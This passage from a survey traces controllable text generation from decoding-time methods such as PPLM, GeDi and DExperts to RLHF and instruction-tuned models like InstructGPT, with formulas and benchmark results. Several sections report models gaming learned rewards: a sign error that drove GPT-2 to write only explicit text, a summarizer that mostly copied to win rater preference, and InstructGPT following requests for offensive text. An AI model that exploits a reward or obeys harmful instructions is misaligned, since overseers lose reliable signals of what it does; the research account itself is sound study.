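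PPLM's main drawback was that it was slow. Krause and colleagues measured 3.116 seconds per token for PPLM on the largest GPT-2, compared with 0.060 seconds for the model alone. PPLM also needs access to the model's internals, and OpenAI's public interface to GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, did not provide gradients.

### Reweighting the next token by hand

A cheaper approach leaves the network alone and changes only its output probabilities. Bayes' rule also holds for a single token:

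$$P(x_i \mid x_{<i}, a) \propto P(x_i \mid x_{<i})\, P(a \mid x_{\le i})$$

The program multiplies each token's probability by the classifier's score for the text including that token, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model has written "The lamp is" and considers three next words, while the user wants a cheerful text:

| Next word | Model's probability | Classifier's score for "cheerful" | Product | New probability |
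|---|---|---|---|---|
| heavy | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| delightful | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| new | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

The products add up to 0.42, and dividing each by 0.42 gives the last column. "Delightful" is now more likely than "heavy", but "heavy" still has about one chance in eight, whereas banning it would reduce its chance to zero.

This calculation is difficult because the classifier has to evaluate text that has only just begun, and do so for every candidate token. A typical vocabulary has more than 20,000 tokens, so an ordinary classifier would have to run thousands of times for each token generated.

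### FUDGE: predicting how the text will end

Yang and Klein trained a classifier specifically for unfinished texts. Their method, Future Discriminators for Generation (FUDGE), uses the per-token formula unchanged, but takes P(a|x_{≤i}) to be the probability that the finished text will have the attribute. To train the classifier, they gave every prefix of each example text the label of the complete text. They reduced computation by using a small classifier and scoring only the model's 200 most probable next tokens.

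Predicting whether the later text will have the desired attribute allows a kind of planning. In a text steered towards the topic of space, the model wrote "a mysterious ship" although "ship" was not on the topic list, because a ship leads easily to a mention of "Earth", which was on the list. PPLM's topic method accounts for only the next position.

Yang and Klein tested FUDGE on poetry by giving the model the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. The model had to write a second line that rhymed, kept the metre and ended a sentence. A separate classifier handled each requirement, and the program added the logarithms of their scores to the model's. FUDGE met all three requirements in 44 percent of attempts, compared with 21 percent for a GPT-2 fine-tuned on the task and none for unmodified GPT-2 or PPLM. Shakespeare's own lines scored 45 percent, because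 the rule-based checker rejected archaic pronunciations and loose rhymes.

In a topic test, human judges found 74 percent of FUDGE's texts on topic, compared with 45 percent of PPLM's without ranking. But FUDGE cannot guarantee that a text meets its constraints. Yang and Klein note that a system could score perfectly on the couplets by blocking every word that breaks the metre or rhyme. Blocking works when a program can detect a violation as soon as it appears. No single word makes a text informal or off topic, so soft constraints needed a method based on probabilities.

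### GeDi: a language model as the classifier

Krause and colleagues removed the need for thousands of classifier runs. GeDi, short for generative discriminator, uses a small language model with control codes, as CTRL does, but does not write with it. One code, c, stands for the desired attribute and another, c̄, for its opposite. The program runs the small model once with each code and obtains two probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. Bayes' rule then turns these into classifier scores:

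$$P(c \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{P(c) \prod_{j=1}^{t} P(x_j \mid x_{<j}, c)}{\sum_{c' \in \{c, \bar{c}\}} P(c') \prod_{j=1}^{t} P(x_j \mid x_{<j}, c')}$$

Krause and colleagues also adjusted the products for text length. They scored every possible next token with two runs of a small model, which they trained both to predict text and to classify it. The combined training made its guidance more accurate.

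The large model's probabilities then change according to

$$P_w(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) \propto P_{LM}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\, P(c \mid x_{\le t})^{\omega}$$

An exponent ω greater than 1 strengthens the control. With ω = 2, the probability of "delightful" in the lamp example would rise from 0.64 to about 0.82. GeDi also removes some of the tokens with the lowest classifier scores.

Comparing two codes largely solved CTRL's problem with its sources. A small model trained on film reviews gives a word like "cinematic" too high a probability under both the positive and the negative code, so the word's probability cancels out of the comparison, while the difference between "superb" and "dreadful" remains. On the book openings, texts steered by GeDi scored 3.65 for positivity in the positive setting and 1.98 in the negative, and only 2 and 7 percent of them, respectively, resembled film reviews. More than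 60 percent did when Krause and colleagues generated the texts with the small model alone. GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token, about a thirtieth of PPLM's time.

### DExperts: an expert and an anti-expert

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, dropped the classifier and compared two language models directly. They fine-tuned an expert on text with the desired attribute and an anti-expert on text with the undesired one. If z is the logits of the large model, and z⁺ and z⁻ are those of the expert and the anti-expert, the new distribution is

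$$\tilde{P}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z_t + \alpha\,(z_t^{+} - z_t^{-})\big)$$

Subtracting logits is equivalent to dividing probabilities, so the formula can also be written as

$$\tilde{P} \propto P \left(\frac{P^{+}}{P^{-}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose the expert gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the anti-expert 0.1. With α = 2, the value Liu and colleagues used against toxicity, the token's weight increases by a factor of (0.4/0.1)² = 16 before rescaling. A token to which both give the same probability keeps its original weight. To protect fluency, the program first removes the large model's least probable tokens, so the experts cannot bring them back.

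Liu and colleagues had GPT-2 continue 10,000 non-toxic prefixes 25 times each. With the experts, the share of prefixes with at least one toxic continuation fell from 52.0 to 12.8 percent. Experts based on the smallest GPT-2 did slightly better, at 11.8 percent. The experts also reduced the share from 51.5 to 11.1 percent for a version of GPT-3, even though OpenAI's interface gave Liu and colleagues only the probabilities of the top 100 tokens at each step.

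The four classifier-like methods differ mainly in where their signal comes from and how much access they need:

| Method | Source of the signal | What it changes | What it needs from the large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | Word list or one-layer classifier | Stored keys and values | Internal states and gradients |
| FUDGE | Classifier trained on unfinished texts | Next-token probabilities | Next-token probabilities |
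| GeDi | Small language model with two opposing codes | Next-token probabilities | Next-token probabilities |
| DExperts | Two small language models | Next-token probabilities | Next-token probabilities |

### Looking ahead and revising whole sentences

Making a model include required words still took a search over possible sentences, and earlier methods often placed the words awkwardly because they ranked partial sentences only by the words so far. NeuroLogic, a later form of beam search, accepts logical combinations of required and forbidden words. *NeuroLogic A\*esque Decoding* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2021) added a lookahead, which continues each candidate sentence for a few tokens and raises its score if a missing required word is likely to appear in them. If a sentence still lacks "snow", for example, the search can choose "winter" over the more probable "summer". Lu and colleagues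 tested the method on CommonGen, a task in which a model writes a plausible sentence from a few given words. With an unmodified GPT-2, the lookahead raised the share of given words in the output only from 96.7 to 97.1 percent, but human ratings rose from 2.50 to 2.70 on a three-point scale. Grid beam search on a fine-tuned GPT-2 included 97.4 percent of the words but was rated 2.01. Given "ball", "dog", "mouth" and "run", it produced "A dog is run over by a ball and mouth agape."

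Other constraints depend on text that comes later, such as writing the middle of a story whose ending is fixed. *COLD Decoding* (Qin, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) handles these by revising all positions of a sentence together. Each constraint i has a function f_i, which is higher when the text satisfies the constraint better. These functions are combined into an energy, $E(y) = -\sum_i \lambda_i f_i(y)$, where λ_i is the weight of the constraint, and texts with lower energy are more probable. The program represents each position as a list of scores for every word in the vocabulary, so it can change the text gradually. It repeatedly updates these scores, ỹ, using $\tilde{y} \leftarrow \tilde{y} - \eta \nabla E(\tilde{y}) + \epsilon$, where η is the step size and ε is random noise. This procedure is called Langevin dynamics. Finally, the program picks a word for each position, mostly from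 GPT-2's own top candidates. In the story task, human ratings of overall coherence averaged 2.96 for COLD, slightly higher than the 2.87 for an earlier gradient method, and 2.70 for a model that ignored the ending.

Diffusion-LM replaced the left-to-right language model. The survey *Diffusion Models* (2022) describes how it starts with a sequence of random vectors and gradually removes the noise until each vector corresponds to a word. The intermediate vectors cover the whole sentence and can change smoothly, so a classifier's gradient can adjust any part of it at any stage. *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation* (2022) reports nearly double the success rate of earlier methods on six control tasks. However, Diffusion-LM had higher perplexity (a sign of less fluent text), generated text much more slowly and took longer to train. It also required a new kind of language model,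 so it lost the main advantage of PPLM and its successors, which could steer a model someone else had already trained.

### The standard test of control

By 2021, most of this work used a common test. Researchers had each method continue a set of short prefixes with text that had a given attribute, then scored the results on three measures. Dathathri and colleagues, for instance, combined 20 prefixes such as "The issue focused" with seven topics and generated three texts for each pair, 420 in all. Yang and Klein reused this design.

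An attribute classifier or human judges determine whether a text has the attribute. Perplexity, a proxy for fluency, is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token under a different language model from the one that wrote the text. A perplexity of 40 means that this second model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens, so lower values suggest more natural text. Diversity is the number of distinct n-grams (sequences of n words) divided by the length of the text. "The lamp, the lamp, the lamp" has two distinct words out of six, so it scores 0.33 for single words.

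In Liu and colleagues' main comparison, every method except CTRL started from GPT-2, so differences among those methods' scores reflect the control method rather than the language model. The test's prefixes never mention the desired attribute. For example, "The issue focused" gives no indication that the text should be about space. The test therefore measures how well a method pushes a model towards a condition, not whether the model could understand that condition in words.

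### Toxicity as a control task

Avoiding toxic language became one of the field's main applications. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) provided a shared set of prefixes for it. They selected 100,000 sentences from a large collection of web text, 25,000 from each of four levels of toxicity, cut each in half, and used the first half as the prefix. Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier, scored the prefixes and the models' continuations from 0 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as toxic.

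For each prefix, Gehman and colleagues generated 25 continuations. They reported the average score of the worst one and the share of prefixes with at least one toxic continuation. Even for non-toxic prefixes, this share was between 44 and 60 percent for all five models they tested, including GPT-3. They then applied several control methods to GPT-2:

| Method | Non-toxic prefixes with at least one toxic continuation |
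|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 48% |
| "Non-toxic" label, learned in further training | 44% |
| Banned list of offensive words | 43% |
| Higher probability for words associated with non-toxic text | 39% |
| Further training on non-toxic documents | 23% |
| PPLM | 17% |

The banned list achieved little, since offensive sentences can avoid the listed words. The simple method of further training on about 150,000 non-toxic documents worked much better. But no method was reliable. Gehman and colleagues found 327 prefixes from which every model, steered or not, produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 or higher.

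PPLM's lead is also less certain than it looks. Because the method was so slow, Gehman and colleagues drew only ten continuations per prefix instead of 25, and a smaller set is less likely to include a toxic text. If all prefixes were equally risky and the draws independent, drawing ten would by itself reduce unmodified GPT-2's figure from 48 to about 23 percent. Liu and colleagues later tested PPLM on a larger GPT-2 with a retrained classifier and found almost no effect, with 51.8 percent for PPLM and 52.0 percent for the unmodified model.

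### What the scores leave open

The sentiment results depended heavily on film reviews. Liu and colleagues trained their experts on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of rated film reviews, and measured success with a classifier trained on the same set. The experts and the classifier could have learned the same quirks of that data, although human judges also preferred DExperts. Dathathri and colleagues used different film reviews for steering and for testing, and their classifier's scores differed widely from those of human judges. CTRL scored 96.6 percent for sentiment with the classifier and 76.7 percent with the judges. A version of GPT-2 tuned on human preferences for positive text scored 77.8 and 13.3 percent. The scores differed partly because the classifier had to choose between positive and negative, while the judges could answer "neither".

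A more serious bias is that toxicity classifiers overestimate toxicity in text that mentions a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man", and in text by African American writers. A method may score well on such a classifier only because it avoids these subjects. Perspective API was also less reliable on machine-written text. Its scores had a correlation of 0.83 with Gehman and colleagues' own judgments for human-written documents, but only 0.65 for GPT-2's output.

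Perplexity can understate or overstate the quality of text. Shakespeare's couplet endings had an average perplexity of 333.8, far worse than GPT-2's 44.3, because the evaluating model was trained on modern English. Yang and Klein also tested a method that adds a fixed bonus to every word on a topic list. It often repeated the listed words over and over, yet its perplexity of 33.8 was better than unmodified GPT-2's 37.1. Human judges rated its fluency at 2.50 out of 5 and FUDGE's at 4.21 in the same comparison.

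Even with perfect measures, a single score for control would say little, because every method can buy more control with less fluency. In DExperts, a larger α makes the attribute more frequent and the text less natural. Liu and colleagues' toxicity results show why both numbers matter:

| Method | Prefixes with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 52.0% | 25.45 |
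| Further training on non-toxic documents | 36.0% | 31.21 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.03 |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 32.41 |

GeDi steers text much better than further training does, but its perplexity is worse. DExperts does better than GeDi on both measures, but Liu and colleagues chose DExperts' setting after looking at the trade-off between steering and perplexity, and ran GeDi with its recommended settings. Krause and colleagues, who used different prefixes and a different way of picking tokens, had found no loss of quality with GeDi in human ratings. Such choices affected comparisons between methods, and in most of these papers the newly proposed method performed best.

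### Why control remained a separate field

By 2022, researchers could steer a general model towards a sentiment or topic fairly well, but only with added components such as classifiers. One reason was the amount of computation needed for retraining. Training CTRL had taken two weeks on 256 cores, and GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was about a hundred times larger. Liu and colleagues considered fine-tuning at such a scale increasingly out of reach for most researchers. Those who could use GPT-3 only through OpenAI's interface could not change its parameters in the way retraining methods required, but they could still adjust its output probabilities.

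The models also did not follow requests. As base models, they only continued a prefix, usually in the same manner. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a large Google language model, reports that the toxicity of the model's continuations closely followed that of the prefix. Researchers therefore kept the constraint outside the prompt, in a code, a classifier or a search procedure.

Finally, each constraint needed its own labelled data, as it had with the task-specific models. Qin and colleagues gave the cost of labelling data for every combination of constraints as a reason to avoid task-specific training. For toxicity, Liu and colleagues used about 160,000 comments that human annotators had marked as toxic and 1.4 million that they had not. For sentiment, they used about 4,000 film reviews for each of the two experts. However, only about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training were enough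 to match GeDi.

GeDi partly overcame this limit. Krause and colleagues trained it on news articles with four topic labels: world, sports, business and science. When they replaced the label with words it had never seen as labels, such as "space", "history" and "education", GeDi steered GPT-2 towards those topics too. This worked well after short, neutral prefixes and less well after longer ones. They tried only topics that were single tokens in the vocabulary, so a user could name a subject but could not ask for a note of 40 to 60 words.

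## 2019 to 2022: training models to do what they are told

While some researchers attached classifiers to GPT-2, others changed the model itself so that people could direct it. They first rewarded it for text that people preferred, one quality at a time. By 2021 they were training models on large collections of written requests, so users could state the constraint in the prompt.

### Rewarding GPT-2 for cheerful text

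The first of these experiments used an ordinary CTG task. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue passages from books. One version was trained to write "positive and happy" continuations and another "vividly descriptive" ones. The model received 32 to 64 tokens of a book and wrote 24 more. The researchers paid people to read four continuations of the same passage and pick the one that best fitted the description, instead of collecting labelled texts.

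They used 5,000 of these choices to train a reward model, a network that reads a passage x with a continuation y and returns a single number, r(x, y). Training adjusted the numbers until they predicted the raters' choices, with the probability of choosing continuation b given by

$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r(x,\,y_b)}}{\sum_{i} e^{r(x,\,y_i)}}$$

This is the softmax function again, applied to four continuations instead of all the tokens in the vocabulary. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a program has the language model write continuations, scores them with the reward model, and changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring text more likely.

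Reward alone would have led to incoherent text, so they subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here π is the model in training, ρ is the original model, and β sets the size of the penalty. On average, the penalty is β times the KL divergence between the two models, the same measure PPLM uses to protect fluency. The raters judged only style, and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

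The model that would score best under this formula is

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This has the same form as Bayes' rule in the classifier methods. If r were the logarithm of a classifier's probability, the second factor would be that probability raised to the power 1/β, much like GeDi's exponent ω. GeDi computes such a product for every token it generates. Reinforcement learning instead trains the model's parameters to approximate the product, so the finished model needs no classifier and runs as fast as the original.

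Ziegler and colleagues compared the models on 1,024 new passages, with three raters for each. The raters preferred the tuned model to the untuned one on 88 percent of passages for sentiment and 86 percent for descriptiveness. On 77 percent of passages, they also preferred it to a model trained to score well on a sentiment classifier, which had itself been trained on Amazon reviews. Collecting 20,000 choices instead of 5,000 made no clear difference.

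Dathathri and colleagues used the positive model as a baseline for PPLM, and it scored 13.3 percent with their judges, far below PPLM's 84.4 percent. Their test used short openings such as "The potato" rather than passages of fiction, which may account for some of the gap. They also objected that the method requires a separately tuned model for every attribute. The instruction to be "positive and happy" was given to the raters and never included in the prompt, so a user who wanted a sad continuation needed another model.

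Ziegler and colleagues were motivated by AI safety. They argued that people express complicated goals and values in language, and that several proposals for supervising more capable AI systems depend on people and models exchanging language. A coding error in one of their training runs showed how much the model's behaviour depended on the reward. The error reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty. The instructions told raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model learned to write only that, even when the passage it was given was innocent. The text was fluent because the reversed penalty still favoured natural language. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

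### Tasks rewritten as instructions

Instruction tuning put the request into the prompt. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a Google base model with 137 billion parameters on 62 existing datasets for tasks such as translation, summarization and sentiment classification. For each dataset, they wrote ten templates that turned its examples into requests. For example, the pair "The dog runs." and "Le chien court." became a request to translate the English sentence into French, followed by the French sentence. Up to three templates per dataset reversed the task, for instance by asking for a film review instead of whether a review was positive.

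The researchers called the tuned model FLAN and tested it on types of task missing from its training. They sorted the datasets into 12 clusters and trained a separate model for each test, leaving out every dataset in the cluster being tested. For example, the model tested on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) was tuned without any inference tasks. With no worked examples in the prompt, FLAN outperformed the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. For this comparison, Wei and colleagues used whichever template had worked best on separate development data.

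The researchers also tested whether the wording of the requests mattered or only the variety of tasks. In one version, they replaced each instruction with the name of the task and dataset, such as "[Translation: WMT'14 to French]", a label that works much like CTRL's control codes. The resulting model did substantially worse on unseen types of task, whether they prompted it with labels or with instructions. This is probably because the label for a new task is unfamiliar, while a new instruction mostly recombines familiar words.

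Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, did a similar experiment with T0, a much smaller model with 11 billion parameters. They trained it on 39 datasets, with about eight prompts for each, taken from a public collection with 36 contributors. They held out four types of task from training. On those tasks, T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets, although GPT-3 was about 16 times larger.

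Training on several wordings of each dataset raised T0's typical score on unseen tasks and generally reduced the differences between wordings. GPT-3 was more sensitive to wording. Sanh and colleagues gave it ten wordings of the same inference task. It scored 58.8 percent with a prompt that its developers had published, while the median for the other nine was 52.96 percent, close to guessing. This sensitivity matters for anyone who wants to state a constraint in ordinary words, because users will phrase the same condition in many ways.

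The two experiments gave opposite results for small models. Instruction tuning made Google's models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks, but it improved even a 3-billion-parameter version of T0. Sanh and colleagues suggested two possible reasons, a different method of initial training and more varied prompts, but did not test them separately.

Both experiments mainly tested whether models gave correct answers, not whether they obeyed constraints. All of T0's main tests measured accuracy, for example in choosing the right ending for a sentence, and most of FLAN's tests also had a correct answer. T0's organizers removed prompts that required explicit counting from their collection. A model could therefore improve greatly on these tests without getting better at writing a note of 40 to 60 words.

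### InstructGPT

The next OpenAI project combined written requests with human preferences. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3 and collected requests that customers had typed into a test page for earlier models, along with some that hired labellers wrote. About 40 contractors provided the human judgments. The training had three steps:

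1. **Demonstrations:** labellers wrote good responses to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. **Rankings:** labellers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt from best to worst. The researchers used rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model with 6 billion parameters.
3. **Reinforcement learning:** the model from the first step answered about 31,000 customer prompts, and the training program adjusted it to earn higher scores from the reward model.

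In the second step, a ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. For each pair, the reward model minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where x is the prompt, y_w the response that the labeller preferred and y_l the other one. If the first response scores 2 points higher, the model predicts an 88 percent chance that a labeller will prefer it. The third step again included a penalty for drifting, this time from the model trained on demonstrations. The researchers also mixed in ordinary next-token training on GPT-3's original data, because reinforcement learning alone had lowered the scores on several standard tests.

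OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the outputs of the smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, with 175 billion. When InstructGPT also had 175 billion parameters, they preferred its outputs 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. The reinforcement-learning run for the largest version took about 1.6 percent of the computation used to train GPT-3.

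Ouyang and colleagues also tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 datasets. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 percent of the time and to the T0 model 79 percent of the time, partly because customers mostly asked for open-ended writing and brainstorming, which made up about 57 percent of their prompts. Classification and question answering made up only about 18 percent.

InstructGPT could also follow requests unlike those in its training data. In one example, the prompt asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 continued the prompt with three more requests for stories. InstructGPT wrote the story, although more than 96 percent of its training data was in English. However, it often answered in English when the request was in another language.

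### Constraints and the user's intention

Labellers rated every output from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, including whether it satisfied the constraint given in the instruction. Ouyang and colleagues give the example "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less." They found that InstructGPT followed explicit constraints more often than GPT-3 did. Their main comparison on this measure combines models of all three sizes, because they had too little data to compare each size separately.

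Unlike a sentiment classifier's score, this evidence came from a person, who answered a single question about whether the output met the customer's stated conditions, whether on length, content or anything else. When an instruction contained several constraints, a yes or no answer did not show which one had failed.

Ouyang and colleagues treated these results as evidence about alignment. They defined an aligned model as one that acts according to the user's intentions, both explicit, such as following instructions, and implicit, such as staying truthful and avoiding biased, toxic or otherwise harmful text. Under this definition, a response that ignores a stated word limit is a small failure of alignment. They also described next-token prediction as a misaligned objective, because predicting what comes next on a web page differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

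The explicit and implicit intentions can conflict, as their toxicity test showed. They placed an instruction in front of prefixes from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the continuations with Perspective API, with these results for the models with 175 billion parameters:

| Instruction before the prefix | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.196 |
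| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction, GPT-3 and InstructGPT were about equally toxic. Asking for politeness lowered InstructGPT's toxicity score but had almost no effect on GPT-3's, and asking for offensive language raised InstructGPT's score much more than GPT-3's. One sentence could now steer the model in either direction, whereas DExperts had needed two extra language models to do this. This control also made InstructGPT easier to misuse, and Ouyang and colleagues considered its tendency to follow even harmful instructions perhaps its greatest limitation.

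### What a new constraint cost

Earlier methods required a new component or retraining for each new constraint, but with an instruction-tuned model the user only had to reword the instruction. The shop with the portable lamp could change "cheerful" to "solemn", or ask for two sentences instead of 40 to 60 words, without collecting any examples. It could also ask for a quality nobody had labelled, such as a note that sounds like a neighbour recommending the lamp.

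Human labelling remained expensive, but developers paid for it once instead of once per constraint. The reward model was needed only during training, so when a customer typed a request, only the language model ran, without the gradient steps or additional models that had slowed decoding-time control.

In exchange, users gave up the guarantees that grid beam search and banned lists offered, because training on demonstrations and preferences only makes compliance more likely. While using InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues noticed that it did worse when an instruction contained several explicit constraints, such as "list 10 movies made in the 1930's set in France", or asked for a summary with a set number of sentences. They did not measure how often this happened.

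Users also lost numerical settings for the strength of control, such as α in DExperts. A user of InstructGPT could write "very cheerful" instead of "cheerful", but had no fixed scale for how much difference the extra word would make.

### Why a preference score hides broken constraints

The main measure of InstructGPT's success was how often labellers preferred its outputs. This score combines accuracy, style, usefulness and obedience in one number, so a model can do well on it while breaking constraints.

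Suppose the shop receives two notes about its lamp, a dull one of 50 words and a lively one of 75, which is 15 over the limit. A rater may not count the words, or may count them and still prefer the lively note. If 70 percent of raters choose it, a reward model that fits their choices will score it higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to write similar notes, including ones that are too long.

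The labelling guidelines for InstructGPT's final evaluation allowed such choices. They included following the user's intention under helpfulness, and gave truthfulness and harmlessness priority over helpfulness for most tasks. In borderline cases, labellers were to ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. A labeller could therefore follow the guidelines and still rank an accurate answer that was too long above an inaccurate one of the right length. That ranking is sensible, but it is weak evidence of whether the model can keep to a length limit.

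Averaging over many prompts can further hide the problem. Suppose one prompt in five sets a word limit, and a new model ignores the limit and loses every comparison on those prompts. If it wins 80 percent of the other comparisons, it still wins 64 percent overall and looks like a clear improvement.

Ziegler and colleagues had already found a similar gap between what raters preferred and what the researchers intended when they trained GPT-2 to summarize. Raters preferred the tuned model's summaries to human-written ones for 96 percent of Reddit posts and 84 percent of news articles. But the model mostly copied, and 98 percent of the sentences in its news summaries came straight from the article. The instructions told raters to penalize inaccurate summaries but did not mention copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. The researchers suspected that some raters checked for copying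 as a quick way to confirm accuracy. They concluded that the raters had judged a different quality from the one the researchers wanted the model to learn. They could see this only by measuring the copying separately.

InstructGPT's labellers answered a yes-or-no question about whether an output obeyed the constraints, separately from ranking outputs by preference. But the reward model learned from the rankings, so breaking a word limit lowered the reward only to the extent that it had changed how labellers ranked the outputs.

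## 2022 to early 2024: the same constraints written as instructions, and what the test then measures

A preference score can hide broken constraints, so researchers needed tests that checked each constraint separately. Controllable text generation already had such tests for sentiment, topic, keywords and length, but they usually gave the model a neutral prefix and left the constraint out of the prompt. Between late 2022 and early 2024, several groups wrote the constraint into the prompt as a sentence and kept much of the rest of the tests, including the classifiers and word counts used to check the output.

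### From labels to sentences

Some of this work gave existing methods a more flexible input. Zhang, Glass and He (2022), in *PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation*, argued that a model trained on a fixed list of labels cannot handle a topic missing from the list. They replaced the labels with commands such as "Please generate an AG news report with a sports topic." To vary the wording, they wrote a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that builds a sentence step by step and chooses among alternatives at random. For example, the rules could turn the label "business" into "business" or "commerce".

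They then adapted FUDGE, which reweights each token with a classifier trained on unfinished texts. Their classifier takes both the command and the unfinished text and estimates whether they match. For training, they paired each text with a true command and a false one, made by changing one or both of the requested properties. On news articles that had to have the right topic and length, this version succeeded 91.4 percent of the time, compared with 88.0 percent for the original FUDGE. But a third version, which kept fixed labels and used yes-or-no classifiers, scored 91.8 percent. Using written commands instead of fixed labels therefore lowered accuracy only slightly, but the improvement over the original FUDGE probably came from the type of classifier.

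Zhou and colleagues trained the language model itself to follow constraints written as instructions. Their method, InstructCTG, derives the constraints from existing text. Given the sentence "He bought a car", a program can extract the keywords "buy" and "car" or count the words, and a template then turns the result into an instruction that the sentence already satisfies. They made a million pairs of instructions and texts for each of five kinds of constraint (keywords, syntax, meaning, style and length) and another million that combined two to five constraints, then fine-tuned the 11-billion-parameter T0 on the pairs.

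Zhou and colleagues left political slant, humour and politeness out of InstructCTG's training data to see whether the model could follow new constraints. With a written description and five examples in the prompt, it satisfied the political constraint 83.4 percent of the time and the two style constraints 87.3 percent. A model fine-tuned on those constraints did only slightly better, at 84.7 and 88.1 percent. When they trained InstructCTG without turning the constraints into sentences, its scores fell to 67.7 and 65.1 percent. FLAN had also generalised to new tasks better with instructions than with labels.

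In a similar test, the model was trained without any length constraints. It still kept to a requested five-word range in 82 percent of cases, compared with 65 percent for the original T0. With five examples, the trained model's score rose to 88 percent.

InstructCTG used a few fixed templates for each constraint, and researchers still convert older tests this way. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (2026) turns PPLM's short prefixes into requests for "a fluent English text" that starts with the prefix and has a given attribute.

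### Forbidding part of a topic

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) tested whether existing models obeyed constraints written as instructions. In *Controllable Text Generation with Language Constraints*, they introduced COGNAC, a benchmark in which each prompt sets a topic and forbids part of it. One prompt lists three UK citizens, two of them politicians, followed by an instruction to continue the list without mentioning any politician. GPT-3 continued with William Lamb, who "served as Home Secretary and Prime Minister".

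The topics came from two databases. WordNet arranges words from general to specific, so a prompt can ask for motor vehicles and forbid cars. Wikidata lists facts about people, such as their citizenship and occupation. The checker searches the output for any name that the database places under the topic or the forbidden category. To vary the wording, the researchers wrote nine templates, had GPT-3 paraphrase them and edited the results, ending up with 35 templates in all. They reserved 29 for the final test.

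They also built a decoding-time method, CognacGen, on a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. It first has GPT-2 list examples of the topic and of the forbidden category, then changes the next-token probabilities to

$$\mathrm{softmax}(o + \alpha\, o^{t} - \beta\, o^{c})$$

Here o is the model's original logits, o^t marks the tokens of topic examples, and o^c marks those of forbidden examples. The settings α and β control the strength of the adjustment. When a name has several tokens, the program follows their order, so it lowers the logit of "noir" only after "pinot".

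The WordNet results show why the two halves of the request need separate scores:

| Model | On topic | Mentions something forbidden | Passes both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) | 86.8% | 74.8% | 12.0% |
| GPT-3 | 57.0% | 34.8% | 22.4% |
| CognacGen | 54.8% | 22.4% | 32.4% |
| InstructGPT | 82.6% | 33.6% | 49.0% |

Among texts that stayed on topic, GPT-3 broke the ban in about 61 percent and InstructGPT in about 41 percent. Across all texts, the two models broke it about equally often, but only because GPT-3 strayed from the topic more. The forbidden category lies inside the topic, so an off-topic text cannot break the ban. Instruction tuning therefore helped with both the topic and the ban, although InstructGPT still failed more often than it passed on both datasets, with a pass rate of 41.9 percent on Wikidata.

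CognacGen's scores on Wikidata also depended on where the prompt put the topic and the ban. It passed 32.6 percent of the time when the topic came before the examples and the ban after them, 17.4 percent when both came before, and 11.4 percent when both came after. On WordNet, the three arrangements gave similar scores.

### Style and counting

In *Bounding the Capabilities of Large Language Models in Open Text Generation*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested a wider range of constraints with 288 prompts. They generated ten outputs for each prompt with text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 that Chen, Li and colleagues call InstructGPT. Crowd workers rated the style of each output from −2 to 2.

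The model's optimistic passages were convincing, with an average rating of 1.58, but its humorous ones averaged −0.11. It often wrote about the requested style instead of writing in it. When asked for humour, it described funny things without being funny, and when asked to make the reader angry, it wrote about anger. Success also depended on the subject. Passages in a prosaic style scored 1.03 when they were about strawberries and 0.07 when they were about sunsets. The raters agreed only modestly (0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so small differences between ratings mean little.

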